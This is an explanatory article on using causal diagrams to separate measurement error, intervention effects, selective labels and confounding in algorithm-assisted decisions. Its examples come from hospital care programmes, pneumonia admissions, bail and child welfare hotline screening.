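# Using causal diagrams to separate measurement error, intervention effects and confounding in algorithm-assisted decisions

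## Algorithm-assisted decisions and the parts of a causal diagram

Courts, hospitals, child welfare agencies and lenders make many decisions with the help of algorithms. Software predicts something about a case, and a person or a fixed rule acts on the prediction. Developers build the software from records of past cases and test it on more records of the same kind. A causal diagram, also called a directed acyclic graph or DAG, shows how such records came about. It consists of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no path of arrows leading back to the variable where it began. Analysts use it to work out which quantities they can recover from the records, under which assumptions, and which they cannot recover.

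*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a large academic hospital that offered extra care to patients with complex illnesses, including dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places were limited, so the hospital ranked patients using an algorithm that predicted their total medical spending for the next year from one year's insurance claims. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost went automatically onto the list for enrolment. For those above the 55th, the primary care doctor received background data and considered whether the patient would benefit. The scores predicted cost well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, but the Black patients were considerably sicker.

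That kind of accuracy leaves four questions open. Cost may not reflect need, since a very ill patient who has no way of getting to the clinic can cost very little. Past care may also have changed the cost. If the programme lowered someone's bill last year by keeping them out of hospital, a model trained on that bill will rate similar patients as low-risk. Some patients have no full-year cost at all, perhaps because they left the insurance plan in March, and they may not resemble those who stayed. And the doctors who chose among the referred patients may have acted on things they saw or heard in the consulting room that aren't in the claims data. Testing the model on new records doesn't answer any of these questions, because the new records have the same faults.

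Keeping these problems apart is easier with a letter for each variable.

| Letter | Name | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Y* | Target outcome | The patient's medical need in the coming year |
| Y | Proxy outcome | The recorded cost of that year's care |
| D | Decision | 1 if the patient enters the programme, 0 if not |
| X | Recorded features | Last year's claims: diagnoses, medications, costs |
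| U | Unrecorded information | What the doctor notices and the claims lack |
| S | Label indicator | 1 if a full year's cost is on file, 0 if not |
| R | Advice assignment | 1 if the doctor sees the algorithm's score, 0 if not |

The letters X, D, Y* and Y come from *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a general diagram of decision-support tools and uses Z where the table has U. Other sources use different letters for the same variables. The epidemiology textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) uses A for the decision and L for the recorded features, and *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) uses T for the decision.

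### Arrows, paths and adjustment

An arrow from X to D means that the recorded features directly affect enrolment for at least one patient. Omitting the arrow is a stronger assumption, because it means that they directly affect enrolment for no patient. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) therefore treats the missing arrows as a diagram's substantive assumptions. An analyst who draws only D → Y* → Y assumes that the programme changes a patient's bill only by changing the patient's health. This is wrong for care management programmes, which, as Obermeyer and colleagues point out, increase spending on primary care and home health assistance, so the diagram also needs an arrow directly from D to Y.

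An arrow shows only that one variable affects another. It does not specify the effect's sign, size or shape, as the definitions in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, a review of applied health research, make explicit. The diagram must also include every common cause of any two of its variables, even if nobody measured that cause. Otherwise, the rules for reading the diagram fail.

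A path is a route from one variable to another that follows arrows in either direction and passes through no variable twice. An open path can produce an association in the data between the variables at its ends. Whether a path is open depends on the variables along it and on which of them the analyst adjusts for. Adjusting for a variable means comparing only patients who share a value of it, or keeping only patients with one particular value.

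In a chain such as D → Y* → Y, the middle variable transmits the effect of the first variable to the last. Here, enrolled patients differ from others in cost because they differ in health. If the chain is the whole diagram, adjusting for health closes it, so the difference in cost disappears among patients in equal health. An analyst estimating the programme's effect on cost should therefore not adjust for health, because doing so removes that effect.

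In a fork, D ← X → Y, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. Last year's diagnoses (X) make enrolment (D) more likely and next year's care more expensive (Y). Enrolled patients will therefore cost more than the others even if the programme has no effect. Adjusting for diagnoses helps because, among patients with the same diagnoses, the fork no longer links enrolment to cost.

A path through a collider, by contrast, is closed until someone adjusts for the collider. In X → D ← U, the collider is enrolment (D). Suppose that half of a clinic's 100 patients have a high score and half show the doctor a worrying sign, with no connection between the two. The clinic enrols the 75 patients who have either. All 25 enrolled patients with a low score show the worrying sign, because they could not have been enrolled without it. Only half of the 50 with a high score show it. An analyst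 who looks only at enrolled patients will therefore find that low scores go with worrying signs, even though the two are unrelated among the clinic's patients as a whole. Adjusting for a consequence of the collider also opens the path, so selecting patients who have a care manager's phone notes on file, which result from enrolment, does not avoid the problem.

Pearl combined these patterns into a single test called d-separation (the d stands for "directional"). A set of variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on the path. It also blocks the path if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants, which are the variables reached by following the arrows from it. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are statistically independent among cases that have the same values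 for the variables in the set. This holds whatever the strength or shape of the individual effects.

Two variables with an open path between them are usually associated, but they can show no association if effects cancel exactly. In an example in *Causal Inference*, a heart transplant raises the risk of death in women and lowers it in men by the same amount. Analysts often assume that such exact cancellation does not occur, an assumption called faithfulness.

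### The back-door rule

Suppose for the moment that the outcome of interest is on record, so that Y will do for Y*, and that the clinic wants to know what enrolment does to it. A back-door path is a path between D and Y that has an arrow pointing into D. When open, it creates an association that is no part of the effect. A set of recorded variables satisfies the back-door rule if it contains no descendant of D and blocks every back-door path. Pearl showed that a formula made up only of recorded quantities then gives the effect:

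P(Y = y if everyone received d) = Σₓ P(Y = y | D = d, X = x) · P(X = x)

The formula averages the outcome rates among patients who received decision d in each group defined by X, weighting each rate by the group's share of the whole population.

*Causal Inference* has a small example that resembles the clinic. Of 20 heart patients, 12 are in critical condition. Within each group, the death rate is the same with or without a transplant: two in three among the critical patients and one in four among the others. But critical patients are more likely to get a transplant (9 of 12, against 4 of 8), so the overall death rate is higher with a transplant (7 of 13, or 54%) than without one (3 of 7, or 43%). The risk ratio is 1.26, which makes the transplant look harmful. Weighting the groups' death rates by their shares of all patients (12/20 and 8/20) gives 50% with or without a transplant, and a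 risk ratio of 1.

A causal diagram helps identify which recorded variables to adjust for, since adjusting for all of them can introduce bias. Adjusting for something that happens after the decision, such as the number of clinic visits following enrolment, would remove part of the effect. A less obvious danger is adjusting for a collider that predates the decision. The textbook's example is a study of whether physical activity affects cervical cancer. Health-conscious women exercise more and see doctors more, so they have more smear tests. A pre-cancerous lesion also affects the test and leads to cancer, which makes the test a collider between health-consciousness and the lesion. The raw comparison is correct because the collider keeps this path closed, but adjusting for the test opens the path and creates bias. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also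 warns about colliders and their descendants.

Adjustment can also satisfy the rule when a common cause is unmeasured. If what the doctor noticed (U) influenced enrolment (D) only through a diagnosis code (X) that she entered in the claims, the back-door path is D ← X ← U → Y. Adjusting for the code blocks this path even though U is not in the data.

Researchers used causal diagrams informally long before these rules existed. Sewall Wright was using structural equations by 1921, and econometricians such as Trygve Haavelmo developed them in the 1940s. Donald Rubin and James Robins built a separate language of hypothetical outcomes in the 1970s and 1980s, and Pearl's 1995 paper connected it to the diagrams. *Causal diagrams for epidemiologic research* (1999) introduced the method to epidemiologists. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) treats it formally and proves theorems about colliders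 and d-separation.

### Potential outcomes and the three assumptions

Potential outcomes define the phrase "if everyone received d", which describes something that never happened. For each patient, Y(1) is the cost if enrolled and Y(0) is the cost if not. Y*(1) and Y*(0) are the patient's need in the same two cases. The effect of enrolment on one patient's cost is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe, because enrolling the patient rules out seeing the same year without enrolment. This is usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference, as in Bulbulia's (2024) tutorial *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*.

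Averages can be estimated. If a coin toss decides who enters the programme and the sample is large enough, the people enrolled resemble everyone else, so their mean cost estimates the mean of Y(1) for everyone. Without random assignment, analysts rely on three assumptions.

Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the decision actually taken: Y = D·Y(1) + (1 − D)·Y(0). It fails if "enrolment" means weekly nurse calls at one site and a leaflet at another, because Y(1) then has no single meaning. It also fails if one patient's enrolment changes another patient's outcome. Coston and colleagues, who studied calls to a child welfare hotline, thought this unlikely in their setting because investigating one family should hardly affect the next. They gave all children in a family the same value of D. The assumption is less safe in a clinic with a fixed number of nurses,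 where enrolling one patient may leave less nurse time for others.

Exchangeability, or no unmeasured confounding, means that Y(d) is independent of D among patients with the same X. This implies that, among patients with identical claims histories, those who entered the programme would have had the same average outcome without it as those who did not enter.

Positivity requires that every kind of patient had some chance of each decision, that is, P(D = d | X = x) > 0 for every x that occurs. The probability of enrolment given X is the propensity score. If the hospital had enrolled everyone above the 97th percentile, its records would not show what happens to such patients without the programme. Only 1.3% of the observations were enrolled, while about 3% were above the threshold, so the records include patients above it who were not enrolled. Data can reveal a failure of positivity that a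 diagram usually would not show. The requirement depends on the question. To estimate outcomes without intervention, Coston and colleagues need only P(D = 0 | X) > 0, and they suggest filtering out cases where the decision to intervene was nearly certain.

The three assumptions together turn a hypothetical quantity into one that the records contain:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, D = 0] = E[Y | X, D = 0]

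Exchangeability gives the first equality, and consistency gives the second. Positivity ensures that there are unenrolled patients to average over. Together, these conditions imply that the average cost patients of a given kind would have without the programme equals the average recorded cost of such patients who did not enrol.

Exchangeability is hard to judge directly because it concerns the independence of quantities that nobody has fully seen. With a diagram, we can look for open paths instead. If X satisfies the back-door rule, exchangeability holds given X. When the only arrows are X → D, X → Y and D → Y, the only back-door path runs through X, so adjusting for X, the claims, is enough. If the doctor also has private knowledge U that affects both D and Y, the diagram gains the arrows U → D and U → Y. The path D ← U → Y is then open, and adjusting for the claims does not close it.

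The harm occurs only if both arrows are present. At the hospital, enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended. If the practice affects cost only through enrolment, and practice and cost have no common cause, the practice opens no back-door path and the analyst can ignore it. Random assignment works by removing every arrow into D, including those from causes no one has thought of.

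Bulbulia argues that causal diagrams are for judging exchangeability, and calls any other use, including for measurement error, "strictly 'off-label'". Guerdan and colleagues use them more widely, to separate proxy error, intervention effects and missing outcomes as well as confounding. This wider use seems defensible, because d-separation applies to Y* and S as it does to any other variable. Bulbulia's caution still has some merit, because an arrow from Y* to Y shows that need affects cost but not how often cost mismeasures need.

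### Identification, and why more data cannot replace it

A causal quantity is identified when the assumptions and the distribution of the recorded data leave only one possible value for it. The two equalities above are an identification argument. Pearl notes that we can prove a quantity is not identified by finding two models that fit the same assumptions and produce identical records but different effects.

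The clinic example gives such a pair of models. Suppose half the patients enter the programme, and 80% of those who enter have high costs the next year, against 20% of those who do not. In the first model, the doctor sees a warning sign in half the patients and enrols exactly those. Of the patients with the sign, 80% will have high costs whether or not they enrol, as will 20% of those without it, so enrolment has no effect. In the second model, the doctor enrols half the patients at random, and the programme itself raises the share with high costs from 20% to 80%. The recorded D and Y have the same joint distribution in both models, so even ten million more records would only make the estimates of the two percentages more precise, without helping to tell the models apart.

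A larger sample reduces chance associations, but it does not remove an association that comes through an open back-door path. The example of the 20 heart patients depends on assumptions in the same way. Their risk ratio of 1 equals the causal risk ratio only if the treated and untreated differed in no relevant way other than their condition at the start. If the doctors also preferred to give hearts to non-smokers, the untreated had an extra risk from smoking, and the same table could occur even if transplants increased the risk of death.

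Recording more variables can help where adding patients cannot, provided the new variables block an open path. But no test on the records can confirm that every such path is blocked, because it would need the value of Y(d) for people who did not receive d. The records also cannot settle which diagram is right, because they are typically compatible with many, as *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* points out. In the clinic's case, a modest experiment would distinguish the two models better than the ten million records. If a coin decided enrolment for a hundred patients, the model with the warning sign predicts high costs for about half of each group, while the other predicts 80% in one group and 20% in the other.

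## Stating which outcome, under which decision and for whom

Before anyone can work out whether a quantity is identified, they have to say what it is. "The patient's risk" is too vague, because it does not settle what she is at risk of, what care she will receive in the meantime or which patients the number should describe. A usable statement names a target outcome with a time limit, a decision and a population. The clinic might want to know how much medical need each of its insured patients would have in the coming year without the extra-care programme:

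E[Y*(0) | X = x], for all insured patients

A model trained in the usual way on the clinic's records estimates E[Y | X = x] instead. Besides replacing need with cost, this mixes patients who enrolled with patients who did not:

E[Y | X] = P(D = 1 | X) · E[Y | X, D = 1] + P(D = 0 | X) · E[Y | X, D = 0]

The weights in the mixture are past enrolment rates. If the clinic doubles the size of the programme, the old mixture is out of date, even if the patients and the care stay the same. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, warn that such predictions are fragile when a pilot programme ends or grows, or when one jurisdiction adopts a model built in another.

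### Accurate records of the wrong situation

In the mid-1990s, a team that included the computer scientist Rich Caruana built models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Their neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86, meaning it had an 86% chance of ranking a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived. But a second model, trained on the same records, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The likely reason, according to doctors, was that they often sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept many of them alive. A hospital that followed the predictions would have given asthmatics low priority for that care.

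The philosopher Eran Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this problem target specification bias, a mismatch between the variable that decision-makers want to predict and the variable that the labels represent. It differs from faulty data entry and inaccurate diagnostic tests, and the deaths in this case were counted correctly. It is also broader than using a different kind of variable as a proxy, such as cost for illness, because it can arise when the label and the target are both deaths. In a summary of the paper, Tal notes that the bias tends to grow as data improve, because intensive care really does protect patients.

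Tal draws a diagram in which a patient's features affect both care and health, and care also affects health. Doctors want a prediction for the same diagram without the arrow from features to care, so that every patient receives the same care, but removing the arrow does not specify which care. For an admission decision, the useful number is the risk of death if the patient goes home. Ranking patients by their risk under intensive care could produce quite a different order.

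Tal suggests that designers compare what the labels reflect, what they were meant to reflect, and what the people affected by the decision want to know. This approach follows metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of all outside disturbance. No laboratory can provide those conditions, so metrologists estimate how far each real clock departs from the definition and include that estimate in the clock's stated accuracy.

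### Risk without help and risk with an opportunity

Guerdan and colleagues describe two policy problems that call for different quantities. In selective intervention, an organisation offers help to people who would be at high risk without it, such as tutoring for students likely to fail. If D = 1 means help, the quantity is E[Y*(0) | X]. In selective opportunity, an organisation grants something desirable, such as a loan or release before trial, and wants to avoid a bad outcome among those who receive it. If D = 1 means granting the loan, the quantity is E[Y*(1) | X].

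A tool may not predict the risk its developers wanted to assess. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) describes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used by a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. The tool's score, from 1 to 20, reflects the likelihood that a child will be removed from home within two years if staff send the case for investigation. This is a risk with the intervention, but Guerdan and colleagues give the tool as an example of selective intervention because its developers wanted to assess the risk of maltreatment before the county stepped in.

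The first version had a second score, for the chance of another referral if staff did not investigate. It was never widely used, largely because county leaders did not support it, and a review found that the risk of re-referral was a poor guide to which cases to investigate. Subtracting one score from the other would not have given the effect of investigating, because the two scores predicted different outcomes under different decisions.

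The developers also built their models on a different population from the one the models would score. They trained and tested them on 46,503 records of investigated referrals, out of 76,964 referral records, but hotline staff need a score for every call. The records also ended in July 2014. At the end of that year, Pennsylvania widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse, and referrals rose. Defining the target population at the start as "all referrals from 2016 onwards" would have made both differences clear.

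### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

An organisation may instead want to find the people its help would benefit most. For a harmful outcome, the quantity is E[Y*(0) − Y*(1) | X], the expected reduction in harm given X. Suppose the clinic has two free places and wants to prevent emergency admissions among four patients.

| Patient | Chance of admission without the programme | Chance with it | Reduction |
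|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Bob | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Cath | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| Dan | 20% | 18% | 2 points |

Ranking by risk selects Ann and Bob and prevents 0.35 admissions on average. Ranking by benefit selects Bob and Cath and prevents 0.55. A model trained on past records could select Ann and Cath, which prevents only 0.30. This would happen if the clinic had always enrolled patients like Bob and never patients like Ann or Cath, because the model would then estimate Bob's risk at 30%, below Cath's.

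One American programme requires unemployed people to attend employment and training services if a model predicts that they will claim benefits for a long time. Liu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Black and colleagues (2003), who found that the predicted length of a claim was in general unrelated to how much the services helped. Liu and colleagues also examine Cook County, Illinois, where officials used predicted risk to recommend supervision for defendants awaiting trial. Supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more among riskier defendants, so the ranking had some value. But the estimated effects were also larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others, a difference that a ranking by risk alone ignores. Liu and colleagues do not think these estimates are enough to settle the policy.

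Ranking by risk can still be defensible. The clinic may believe that Ann has the strongest claim because she is the sickest, even if the programme does little for her. Liu and colleagues accept such arguments, but want organisations to make them openly as moral arguments and not assume that helping the people at highest risk is also efficient. Benefit is also much harder to estimate than risk, because nobody sees both potential outcomes for the same person.

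Adding places may matter more than improving targeting. With three places, even choosing patients by risk would prevent 0.60 admissions, more than the best possible choice of two patients. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Perdomo (2023) that reaches a similar conclusion for programmes with very scarce resources.

### When prediction is enough

Some decisions need no estimate of a causal effect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella with an official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The official needs to know whether dances cause rain. The person with the umbrella only needs a forecast. If π(D, Y) is the payoff from decision D when the outcome is Y, then

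dπ/dD = ∂π/∂D + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂D)

The first term is the direct payoff of the decision, which depends on the outcome Y and so requires a prediction of Y. The second term contains the effect of the decision D on Y. An umbrella has no effect on rain, so the second term is zero and the causal diagram has no arrow from D to Y.

Their main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. Using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, they predicted deaths between one and twelve months after surgery. Overall, 4.2% of patients died in that period, but among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, about 44% did, according to the paper's table (the main text gives 56%). In a simulation, reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to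 eligible patients with lower risk avoided 10,512 futile procedures and freed $158 million a year.

This is a good case for prediction, partly because the study took causation into account. It left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself might have caused. It also checked whether the riskiest patients stood to gain the most, and found that signs of likely benefit, such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk. However, the simulation also assumes that a model trained on people who had the operation works for people who did not. If surgeons had turned some of them away for frailty that the claims do not show, their predicted risks would be too low.

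Kleinberg and colleagues also count bail as a prediction problem, although detention affects whether a defendant commits a crime. Prediction can still work because a detained defendant has little opportunity to offend in the community. The outcome under detention is therefore close to zero for everyone, and the risk if released is roughly the number of crimes that detention would prevent. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about cash payments to people on the verge of homelessness. If the payment almost always works, ranking people by risk or by benefit gives the same list. But the ranking must use the risk without the payment, which a model trained on a mixture of paid and unpaid cases does not estimate.

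Outside such cases, Liu and colleagues argue that developers should treat a prediction tool as an intervention, because introducing it changes how an organisation makes decisions, and should judge it by the results of that change, not by accuracy alone. Supporters of prediction partly agree. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that the value of machine learning in bail decisions depends on a clear link from predictions to decisions, a full account of the payoffs and unbiased estimates of what other decisions would have led to.

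Supporters can also point to Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), who in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* calculated the social return on algorithmic tools in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that each produced large benefits at no net cost to the government. Ludwig and colleagues take this as a reason for more research and careful evaluation, not necessarily for expanding the tools. The remaining dispute is mostly about how often a decision resembles carrying an umbrella, which does not affect whether it rains. Programmes that offer help usually differ, because they aim to change the outcome.

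### Scores, decisions and outcomes

An accurate score does not guarantee good decisions, and good decisions may not improve outcomes if the help that follows is weak. In Allegheny County, Chouldechova and colleagues found that a newer type of model had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for a copy of the model in use. Whether this better score matters to families depends on the staff, and supervisors overrode nearly one in four of the cases that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation.

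The overrides may have been sensible, because hotline staff hear the allegation, which the model does not use. It would be unfair to judge staff only by how each case turned out, since a reasonable decision can end badly. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend a standard that considers what the decision-maker could know at the time. Whether the tool makes children safer is a separate question, and answering it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the tool, ideally from a randomised trial.

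A tool that aims at the right quantity can still fail at the second stage. In a large pilot described by Liu and colleagues, Behncke and colleagues (2009) randomised which caseworkers could see a tool that recommended the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. By contrast, a six-year trial at Georgia State University found that a data-driven advising scheme raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. This was the effect of the whole scheme, including the advisers, so it does not show what the predictions contributed.

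### The Oracle Test and the pull of accuracy

Suppose an oracle could say without error which children will enter foster care. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest considering which worries would remain, an exercise they call the Oracle Test. They discuss four:

- Foster care may be a poor proxy for severe maltreatment, and a worse one for some racial groups than for others.
- The decision may depend on things other than the risk of foster care.
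- The oracle gives no reasons.
- Knowing that a child will enter care does not reveal whether help could prevent it.

The pneumonia model also fails the test, since a perfect forecast of recorded deaths would still rank asthmatics as low-risk. But because the test assumes an oracle that is right about everyone, it cannot reveal faults that make a real model inaccurate, such as training it only on families the county investigated.

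Developers do not have an oracle, and the accuracy figures they do have can influence which target they choose. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) tested this with 48 participants from science and engineering fields who had some training in machine learning. Participants used a survey of students during the pandemic to choose a proxy for whether COVID-19 had harmed a student's academic performance or mental health. They could use any of ten yes-or-no survey variables or combine two with "or", which gave 55 candidates. The software trained a model for each candidate they tried and displayed its sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model identified.

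Each participant used two of four interfaces. One of the four gave no recommendations, and the other three ranked candidates by sensitivity, by relevance to the goal, or by both. A language model estimated relevance from the similarity of the wording. Its estimates agreed with those of human judges about as well as the judges' estimates agreed with one another.

People who had no recommendations, or who saw candidates ranked by sensitivity, chose proxies that were easier to predict but less relevant. Having no recommendations lowered relevance by more than one standard deviation compared with seeing candidates ranked by both sensitivity and relevance. Those participants tended to start with relevant proxies and move towards more sensitive ones as they tried more. They did not seem to notice, since all four groups rated their final choices as moderately relevant.

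The relevance score was both shown to participants as an aid and used to measure the results, which could have made the interfaces that displayed it look better than they were. But Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured relevance from the participants' own judgments. Experts working on a real system might be less swayed by accuracy than students in a session of about an hour. Similar wording is also a weak test of whether a measure captures a causal target. "Harmed by COVID-19" implies a comparison with how the same student would have fared without the pandemic, and a survey answer about feeling worried does not contain that comparison, however closely its wording matches the goal.

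## Drawing the diagram from how the data were produced

A target such as E[Y*(0) | X] defines what the clinic wants to know. Whether the clinic can estimate it from its records depends on how they were produced: who saw what, who decided, what happened next and who wrote it down. Guerdan and colleagues drew a general diagram of this process for decision-support tools. They reviewed cases from courts, hospitals, child welfare and hiring, drafted candidate diagrams and then looked for counterexamples, partly in discussions with researchers from other disciplines.

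### The arrows in the general diagram

The diagram splits the decision D into the human's decision, D_H, and the algorithm's prediction, D_A. The recorded features X affect both, but the unrecorded information U affects only D_H, because the algorithm has no access to it. In records from before the tool was introduced, D is D_H. Afterwards, the human may take the prediction into account, which makes D_A a cause of D_H, or a fixed rule may combine D_H and D_A.

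The decision then affects the target outcome Y* and the proxy outcome Y, and Y* affects Y.

| Arrow | If it is there | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| X → D_H | The claims history affects the doctor's choice for at least one patient | The doctor ignores the claims |
| U → D_H | Something outside the claims affects the doctor's choice for at least one patient | The doctor goes by the claims alone |
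| X → D_A | The score depends on the claims | The score ignores the claims |
| D → Y* | The programme changes at least one patient's medical need | The programme changes nobody's need |
| D → Y | The programme changes at least one patient's bill by some route other than need | The programme changes bills only by changing need |
| Y* → Y | Need affects the bill | Need has no effect on the bill, so cost is a poor proxy |

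The diagram has no arrow from U to D_A. If a developer later adds the doctor's typed notes to the model's inputs, those notes move from U to X, and U then contains only what the doctor noticed but did not type.

Researchers seldom explain the arrows in their diagrams. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* examined diagrams from 144 health research articles and found that only eight gave citations for any of their arrows. The people who do the work being studied are often the best source for this information. A caseworker, for example, knows whether she reads the family's file before or after deciding. *Reflection on modern methods* points out that experts in a field can help build a diagram without fully understanding the mathematics. If nobody is sure whether an arrow exists, *Assumptions and analysis planning in studies with missing data in multiple variables*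 recommends including it. This is cautious, but with too many arrows, it may no longer be possible to identify the quantity of interest from the records.

The published diagram has no separate variable for whether an outcome is on record. Guerdan and colleagues treat missing outcomes as a consequence of D, which works when the decision alone determines whose outcomes are recorded, but not for the patient who left her insurance plan in March. Adding the label indicator S lets the diagram show each cause of missing outcomes. S gets an arrow from D if enrolled patients are more likely to stay in the plan, from X if older patients are, and from U if the doctor knew that a patient was about to move away. An analyst who uses only complete records is adjusting for S. Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020), in *Causal Diagrams*, recommend drawing this kind of selection even when the analyst can't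 avoid it.

### Can the decision change the outcome?

The first choice in adapting the diagram is whether to keep the arrows from D to the outcomes. They belong in a diagram of pretrial release because detention limits offending. Guerdan and colleagues call such outcomes decision-dependent. In an experiment by Park and colleagues (2019), people counted jellybeans in a picture with an algorithm's help. Their guesses could not change the number of jellybeans, so the outcome is decision-independent and the diagram has no arrows from D to the outcome.

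This choice determines how unrecorded information affects the analysis. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge or caseworker who reacts to a person's demeanour, which the data don't record. Suppose a judge tends to release defendants who seem calm, and calm defendants are less likely to reoffend. The path D ← U → Y* is then open. Released defendants are less risky than detained defendants with the same recorded features, so a model trained on released defendants will underestimate the risk of those detained.

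Suppose someone counting jellybeans can see the jar from a second angle and the algorithm can't. The true count affects what she sees, which affects her guess, so her guess and the count are again associated through U. But nobody is estimating the effect of the guess on the count, and the count is recorded for every picture. The association only means that her guesses are informative, and combining them with the algorithm's may be more accurate than either alone. Holstein and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of advantage in an experiment where they trained a model to predict house prices without three of the eight features they showed to participants.

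Guerdan and colleagues therefore describe unrecorded information as a threat in some tasks and an opportunity in others. In practice it can be both, since a judge's impression of a defendant may improve her decision and also distort the records that developers later use for training.

The question of whether the decision can change the outcome is about the decisions that shaped the training records. In a study by Green and Chen (2019), volunteers judged the risk of past defendants, and their answers affected nobody. Guerdan and colleagues still class the task as decision-dependent, because judges had already decided which defendants could be re-arrested. Of the 72 laboratory experiments on algorithm-assisted decisions that Guerdan and colleagues reviewed, 66 treated the proxy as the target, gave the person and the algorithm the same information, and ignored any effect of the decision on the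 outcome. The results of those 66 may carry over to other counting tasks, but they are a doubtful guide to bail decisions.

Some decisions don't fit into either group. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) discusses doctors who decide whether to test a patient for a heart attack. The test doesn't change whether the patient has had one, but without it there is no diagnosis on file. A diagram that includes S would therefore have an arrow D → S and no arrow D → Y*. Unrecorded information is still a problem, even though the decision doesn't change the target. If doctors test the patients who look worst, those patients will be more likely to have had a heart attack than untested patients with the same recorded features.

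### Five problems and their arrows

Guerdan and colleagues use the diagram to separate five problems with recorded outcomes. One is measurement error, which can arise in any task. They limit the other four to tasks with decision-dependent outcomes. The table applies all five to bail and adds S.

| Problem | Arrows | In bail decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Y* → Y, plus anything else that affects Y | Police miss some offences and arrest some innocent people, so re-arrest differs from reoffending |
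| Intervention effects | D → Y* and D → Y | Detention changes whether a defendant can offend |
| Selective labels | D → S | The records show behaviour on release only for defendants whom a judge released |
| Selection bias | X → D and U → D | Judges release some kinds of defendant more often than others |
| Confounding | D ← U → Y* | The judge reacts to a demeanour that also bears on reoffending |

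In the original version, intervention effects and selective labels both come from the arrow between D and the outcomes. A separate arrow for selective labels shows that either problem can occur alone. The heart attack test has selective labels without an intervention effect. A care programme that lowers bills has an intervention effect even if the insurer has a full year's bills for everyone. The corrections also differ. Adjusting for which defendants judges released does not account for offences that police never discover.

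"Selection bias" is the most confusing of the five names. Guerdan and colleagues use it when X or U influenced past decisions, so that some groups are over- or under-represented among the recorded outcomes. They cite Kallus and Zhou (2018) on models that predicted re-arrest less well for groups whom judges had historically denied bail. Their usage resembles the traditional meaning in descriptive epidemiology, which *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines as systematic error in choosing a representative sample.

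In causal research, epidemiologists now usually use "selection bias" more narrowly. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) reserves the term for bias from adjusting for a common effect of two variables, where one is the treatment or a cause of it and the other is the outcome or a cause of it. An arrow from X to D is not enough. In one of the paper's examples, a study tests whether HIV treatment prevents AIDS, and the treatment in fact has no effect. Some treated patients drop out because of side effects, and some very ill patients drop out because they can't get to the clinic. A treated patient who stays is then less likely to be very ill than an untreated one who stays, since either reason could have made her leave. Among the patients who remain, the treatment therefore appears to protect against AIDS. Randomising the treatment would not prevent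 this, because patients drop out afterwards.

Bail records can have both kinds of selection bias. Released defendants don't represent all defendants, and release is also a collider, like enrolment at the clinic. If judges release people with long criminal records only when something else about them is reassuring, a model given only the criminal records will underestimate the risk associated with a long record.

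Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, call the two kinds internal and net-external bias. In the simplest case, where treatment doesn't affect who is in the sample, internal bias makes the estimate wrong even for the people in the sample. Net-external bias means that an effect estimated correctly for them is wrong for the wider population. Even epidemiologists use overlapping labels. Suzuki and colleagues describe one pattern that some authors call selection bias and others call confounding, so it is safer to give the arrows along with the name.

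### Features that are effects, and decisions that repeat

Guerdan and colleagues don't fix the direction of the links between X or U and the outcomes, so their diagram represents a family of causal diagrams. A feature in X can cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease, or be caused by it, as a positive test result is caused by an infection.

A prediction model can use either causes or effects of an outcome as features. But suppose that a disease causes a test result, the result leads to treatment, and the treatment changes the disease. If each is drawn as one variable, the links form a loop, which a causal diagram can't contain. When X and U both affect the decision and the decision affects both outcomes, any link between X or U and an outcome must run towards the outcome to avoid a loop. Guerdan and colleagues require the analyst to leave out one of the links in the loop, and they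 limit their diagram to settings without a sequence of decisions.

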